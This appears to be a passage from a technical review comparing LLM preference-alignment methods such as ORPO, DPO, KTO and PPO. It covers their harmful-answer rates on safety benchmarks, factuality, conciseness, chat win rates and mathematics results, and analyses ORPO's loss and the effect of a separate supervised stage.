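*Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods* (Janiak, Moska and colleagues, 2026) compared five ways of training LLaMA-7B. All five began with supervised training on ordinary instructions, with no safety data. Four then added a second stage using PPO, DPO, KTO (which learns from single answers marked good or bad) or ORPO, on about 10,000 ordinary examples and 11,000 safety examples. Each safety pair contained a safe answer and an unsafe one.

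The table shows how often each model gave a harmful answer to a harmful prompt. The first set of prompts comes from PKU-SafeRLHF, which also supplied the safety training data. The other two sets come from datasets the models had not trained on. The sampling temperature was 0.1, so the models nearly always produced their most likely tokens.

| Method | Familiar prompts | BeaverTails | DataAdvisor |
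|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 17.4% | 57.9% | 91.4% |
| PPO | 6.1% | 18.0% | 0.4% |
| DPO | 1.9% | 12.6% | 2.6% |
| KTO | 4.5% | 31.2% | 37.1% |
| ORPO | 7.4% | 39.0% | 50.1% |

ORPO was almost as safe as PPO on familiar prompts, but it answered 40% to 50% of harmful requests when the prompts were unfamiliar. No method wrongly refused more than about 3% of ordinary prompts, so DPO and PPO did not get their better scores by refusing everything.

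Janiak and colleagues suggest that ORPO's supervised term may be why it did much worse than DPO on unfamiliar prompts. That would make sense if the model had learned to copy the refusals in its training data without learning to avoid harmful answers more generally. But KTO, which has no supervised term, also did much worse than DPO on these prompts. ORPO's learning rate was eight times DPO's, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the supervised term.

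DPO's advantage looks much less secure in a second experiment, where Janiak and colleagues repeated the comparison, without PPO, on a newer model, Qwen2, at a temperature of 1.0. The table gives the rate of harmful answers for both models at that temperature.

| Method | LLaMA, BeaverTails | LLaMA, DataAdvisor | Qwen2, BeaverTails | Qwen2, DataAdvisor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 11.0% | 2.4% | 42.4% | 42.1% |
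| KTO | 28.6% | 34.3% | 16.9% | 15.8% |
| ORPO | 41.6% | 45.8% | 47.6% | 59.8% |

On Qwen2, ORPO was still the least safe of the three preference methods, but DPO was now only 5 points better on BeaverTails, and KTO was the safest. Some of the Qwen2 results look strange. For example, with supervised training alone, the model gave harmful answers to 0.4% of BeaverTails prompts but 83.4% of DataAdvisor prompts. ORPO did poorly on unfamiliar prompts with both models, while DPO did well with only one.

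### The other four qualities

Janiak and colleagues also measured factuality, conciseness, diversity and proactivity, which here means offering a constructive alternative when refusing a harmful request. For every quality except diversity, Llama-3.1-70B judged whether the model's answer was at least as good as a reference answer. The table shows results for LLaMA-7B at a temperature of 0.1. The proactivity results use the BeaverTails prompts, and the others use AlpacaEval prompts.

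| Method | Factuality | Conciseness | Proactivity | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 62.0% | 53.4% | 9.8% | 0.17 |
| PPO | 58.9% | 58.4% | 42.8% | 0.17 |
| DPO | 63.4% | 31.7% | 55.8% | 0.20 |
| KTO | 65.8% | 37.8% | 29.8% | 0.20 |
| ORPO | 64.2% | 53.0% | 22.0% | 0.19 |

ORPO was about as factual as DPO and much less wordy. Long answers probably helped DPO's proactivity score, because a longer refusal has more room for advice, but DPO was also verbose on harmless questions. ORPO stayed about as concise as the supervised model it started from, which Janiak and colleagues attribute to the supervised term in its loss.

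On instructions like those in training, ORPO had the highest factuality score of the five methods, at 80.3%. On a harder set, it scored 77.1%, below DPO at 82.7% and KTO at 83.9%. Its ranking also fell on unfamiliar safety prompts.

The evidence on diversity is mixed. By one measure, which compares the meanings of a model's answers, ORPO was the only preference method that did not reduce diversity below the supervised model's. But when Hong and colleagues sampled five answers to each prompt, ORPO's answers were more alike than DPO's, with average similarities on Phi-2 of 0.89 and 0.80. ORPO's answers to different prompts were less alike than DPO's, and they take this to mean that ORPO tailored its answers more closely to each instruction.

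The judge model's safety ratings are more reliable than its other ratings. People agreed with 98.4% of the safety ratings they checked, but only 77.6% of the factuality ratings and 63.2% of the conciseness ratings. The paper's tables also give two different conciseness scores for PPO on the same AlpacaEval prompts, 58.4% and 17.1%, so the paper's finding that PPO best balances brevity and proactivity needs checking.

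ORPO doesn't require a supervised checkpoint, but this comparison starts from one, so it tests ORPO's loss but not its single-stage procedure. That may also have put ORPO at a disadvantage, because its supervised term repeats training the model has already had.

### Giving ORPO a separate supervised stage

Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2026), in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, tested this directly by training Llama 3.1 8B with ORPO in three ways, using only UltraFeedback. The first applied the original loss to the pretrained model. The second applied the same loss after a separate supervised stage, as Janiak and colleagues did. The third kept the separate stage but removed the supervised term from the loss, leaving only the preference term. They tuned the learning rate for each and allowed the single-stage version up to two passes over the data,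 to keep the amount of training similar.

| Training | AlpacaEval 2, length-adjusted | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 6.7% | 3.5% |
| ORPO in one stage | 14.8% | 8.4% |
| Supervised stage, then full ORPO loss | 13.4% | 7.7% |
| Supervised stage, then ORPO's preference term only | 24.1% | 15.3% |
| Supervised stage, then DPO | 23.4% | 17.5% |

Separating ORPO's supervised and preference training into two stages raised its win rate by 9 points on AlpacaEval 2 and nearly doubled it on Arena-Hard, making it about as good as DPO. Adding a supervised stage while keeping the supervised term in the second stage didn't help, so the gain came from using only the preference term in that stage.

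The one-stage version did best with $\lambda$ at 1.0, the highest value Gorbatovski and colleagues tried, whereas Hong and colleagues used 0.1 for Mistral. A mild penalty was therefore not enough for open-ended chat in this experiment, which fits Hong and colleagues' finding that a larger $\lambda$ helps with open-ended writing.

Gorbatovski and colleagues argue that the supervised term may be redundant because the preference term already contains one. Their algebra splits it into three parts:

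$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{OR}} = -\log P_w - \log(1 - P_l) + \log\big(P_w(1 - P_l) + P_l(1 - P_w)\big)$$

The first part of the odds-ratio term is the ordinary supervised loss. In the example with likelihoods of 0.4 and 0.3, the three parts are 0.916, 0.357 and −0.777, which add up to 0.496 as before. But the full term depends only on the ratio of the two odds, so halving both leaves it unchanged. It doesn't by itself keep the chosen answer's likelihood from falling, and without the separate supervised term, ORPO loses its main protection against likelihood displacement. The experiment is better evidence than the algebra that the separate stage works.

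Merging supervised and preference training doesn't always hurt, since Pang, Yuan and colleagues' combined loss worked well on school mathematics. But their supervised term was much weaker than ORPO's, whose upward push is about 3 times the downward push even with $\lambda$ at 1.0. The relative weight of the supervised term may therefore matter more than the number of training stages.

The separate supervised stage doesn't have to use much data. Gorbatovski and colleagues varied the amount of supervised data from 1% to 100% of UltraChat, a set of about 208,000 conversations. With 5% to 10% of it, the methods reached at least 95% of their full-data scores. With only 3%, DPO and IPO did better than ORPO, perhaps because they use a reference model, which can stabilize training. With enough supervised data, two-stage ORPO can match DPO without a reference model, but it no longer saves a training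 stage.

### Adding a beta setting

ORPO has no equivalent of DPO's beta. Its $\lambda$ changes how much the preference term counts in the total loss, but not how large a lead the chosen answer needs before training on a pair slows down. Gorbatovski and colleagues added a beta that multiplies the difference between the two log odds:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\mathrm{odds}_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\mathrm{odds}_\theta(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

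With a beta of 1, this is ORPO's ordinary preference term. With a smaller beta, a pair continues to affect training for longer. For example, when the log odds differ by 3, the pair's weight has fallen to 9% of its starting value with a beta of 1, but only to 36% with a beta of 0.5.

Tuning beta raised two-stage ORPO's win rate by 3.5 points on AlpacaEval 2 with the 8-billion-parameter Llama, and by 7 points on summaries of Reddit posts with a 3-billion-parameter Llama. A beta of 0.5 worked best in both cases. These gains are smaller than the gain from separating the stages, but they show that some of ORPO's apparent weakness came from not having beta as a setting.

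### What explains the remaining differences?

Gorbatovski and colleagues then compared eight direct methods, all with a separate supervised stage and a tuned beta. Four of them (DPO, IPO, SimPO and ORPO's preference term) were pairwise, meaning their loss depends only on the gap between the two answers' scores. The other four were pointwise, meaning they raise the chosen answer's score and lower the rejected answer's score separately.

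With the 8-billion-parameter Llama, the pairwise methods won between 19.0% and 21.5% of comparisons on Arena-Hard, and the pointwise ones between 13.5% and 17.3%. At this size, no other split of the eight methods into two groups of four produced a larger gap on any measure. The pairwise methods also did better with Mistral 7B. Scoring answers by their odds, as ORPO does, was not consistently better or worse than scoring them by comparison with a reference model, as DPO does.

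Gorbatovski and colleagues explain this result by noting that some prompts have high scores for all their answers and others have low ones. Suppose a model scores the chosen answer at 5 and the rejected answer at 4. A pairwise loss depends only on the gap, which is 1, just as it would be if the scores were −4 and −5. A simple pointwise loss pushes the chosen score above 0 and the rejected score below 0. It therefore pushes the rejected score down with a weight of 0.98 and hardly changes the chosen one, even though the order is already right. They think this takes capacity the model could use for pairs it still ranks wrongly.

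The researchers expect the difference to matter most on tasks of intermediate difficulty. On easy tasks, the model has enough capacity for both jobs, and on very hard ones it has too little for either method to do well. The results broadly fit this explanation. On the relatively easy Reddit summarization task, seven of the eight methods won more than 90% of comparisons with human-written summaries. The 3-billion-parameter Llama also showed no clear split on the harder UltraFeedback task. But the researchers proposed the explanation after seeing the results, and their controlled test of it used networks with at most eight hidden units.

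ORPO's supervised term also raises the probability of the chosen answer regardless of how far it is already ahead of the rejected one, so the same reasoning might explain why removing the term helped. Gorbatovski and colleagues' comparison of the eight methods doesn't test this, because they had already removed the term.

### ORPO on mathematics

Gorbatovski and colleagues also tested two-stage ORPO on mathematics, where answers can be checked without a judge model. They trained two Qwen 2.5 models on about 78,000 worked solutions and then on 53,000 preference pairs. The table shows the average percentage of correct answers.

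| Benchmark | 7B, supervised | 7B, DPO | 7B, ORPO | 14B, supervised | 14B, DPO | 14B, ORPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 66.8 | 83.0 | 83.0 | 71.6 | 87.3 | 86.9 |
| MATH-500 | 36.7 | 50.1 | 48.8 | 40.1 | 54.7 | 55.0 |
| AMC 2023 | 17.1 | 26.4 | 26.4 | 17.2 | 27.6 | 28.8 |
| AIME 2024 | 0.8 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 2.2 | 2.2 |

ORPO and DPO performed about equally well. Both did much better than supervised training, except on AIME, where no method solved enough problems for a useful comparison. ORPO's best beta was 0.001 for the smaller model and 0.005 for the larger one. These values are at least 100 times lower than its best beta for chat with Llama 3.1 8B, so developers can't assume that a setting that works for one task will work for another.

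In *Data Diversification Methods In Alignment Enhance Math Performance In LLMs*, Dokmeci, Wu and colleagues (2025) kept ORPO's supervised term. They started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which already follows instructions, and had it write five solutions to each problem. They paired a correct solution with an incorrect one, which gave 1,100 to 1,600 pairs for each of four ways of generating solutions. Their own method, one of the four, asks the model for five different approaches to a problem and then has it write out a solution for each. The table shows accuracy on GSM8K, averaged over five passes of training. The model scored 76.1% before training.

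| How the model generated solutions | Supervised | ORPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 74.2% | 76.5% | 76.8% | 78.9% |
| Prompted to reason and reflect | 73.7% | 77.1% | 74.5% | 53.0% |
| Tree search | 76.6% | 77.9% | 77.3% | 59.7% |
| Five different approaches | 75.7% | 76.8% | 79.3% | 81.5% |

ORPO was the most consistent of the preference methods. Its average stayed within 1.4 points regardless of where the pairs came from, while SimPO's ranged over 28 points. Dokmeci and colleagues found that many incorrect solutions from the reasoning prompt were repetitive and of very low quality, which may have made them poor training data for SimPO. ORPO penalizes rejected answers less strongly, so low-quality ones can do less damage.

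ORPO also gained the least from the best data, which contained solutions based on five different approaches. It improved on the starting model by only 0.7 points, compared with 3.2 for DPO and 5.4 for SimPO. A loss that relies mainly on imitation should gain little here, because the model had written the correct solutions itself and had little to learn from copying them. On the harder MATH-500, the three methods were within a point of one another with this data, and a difference that small could easily be chance with 500 problems.

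Dokmeci and colleagues also found that the learning rate recommended in the original ORPO paper was too high for mathematics and significantly lowered accuracy. Their results, like those from Qwen 2.5, come from models that had already undergone supervised training, so neither experiment shows how well ORPO can teach mathematics to a pretrained model in a single stage.
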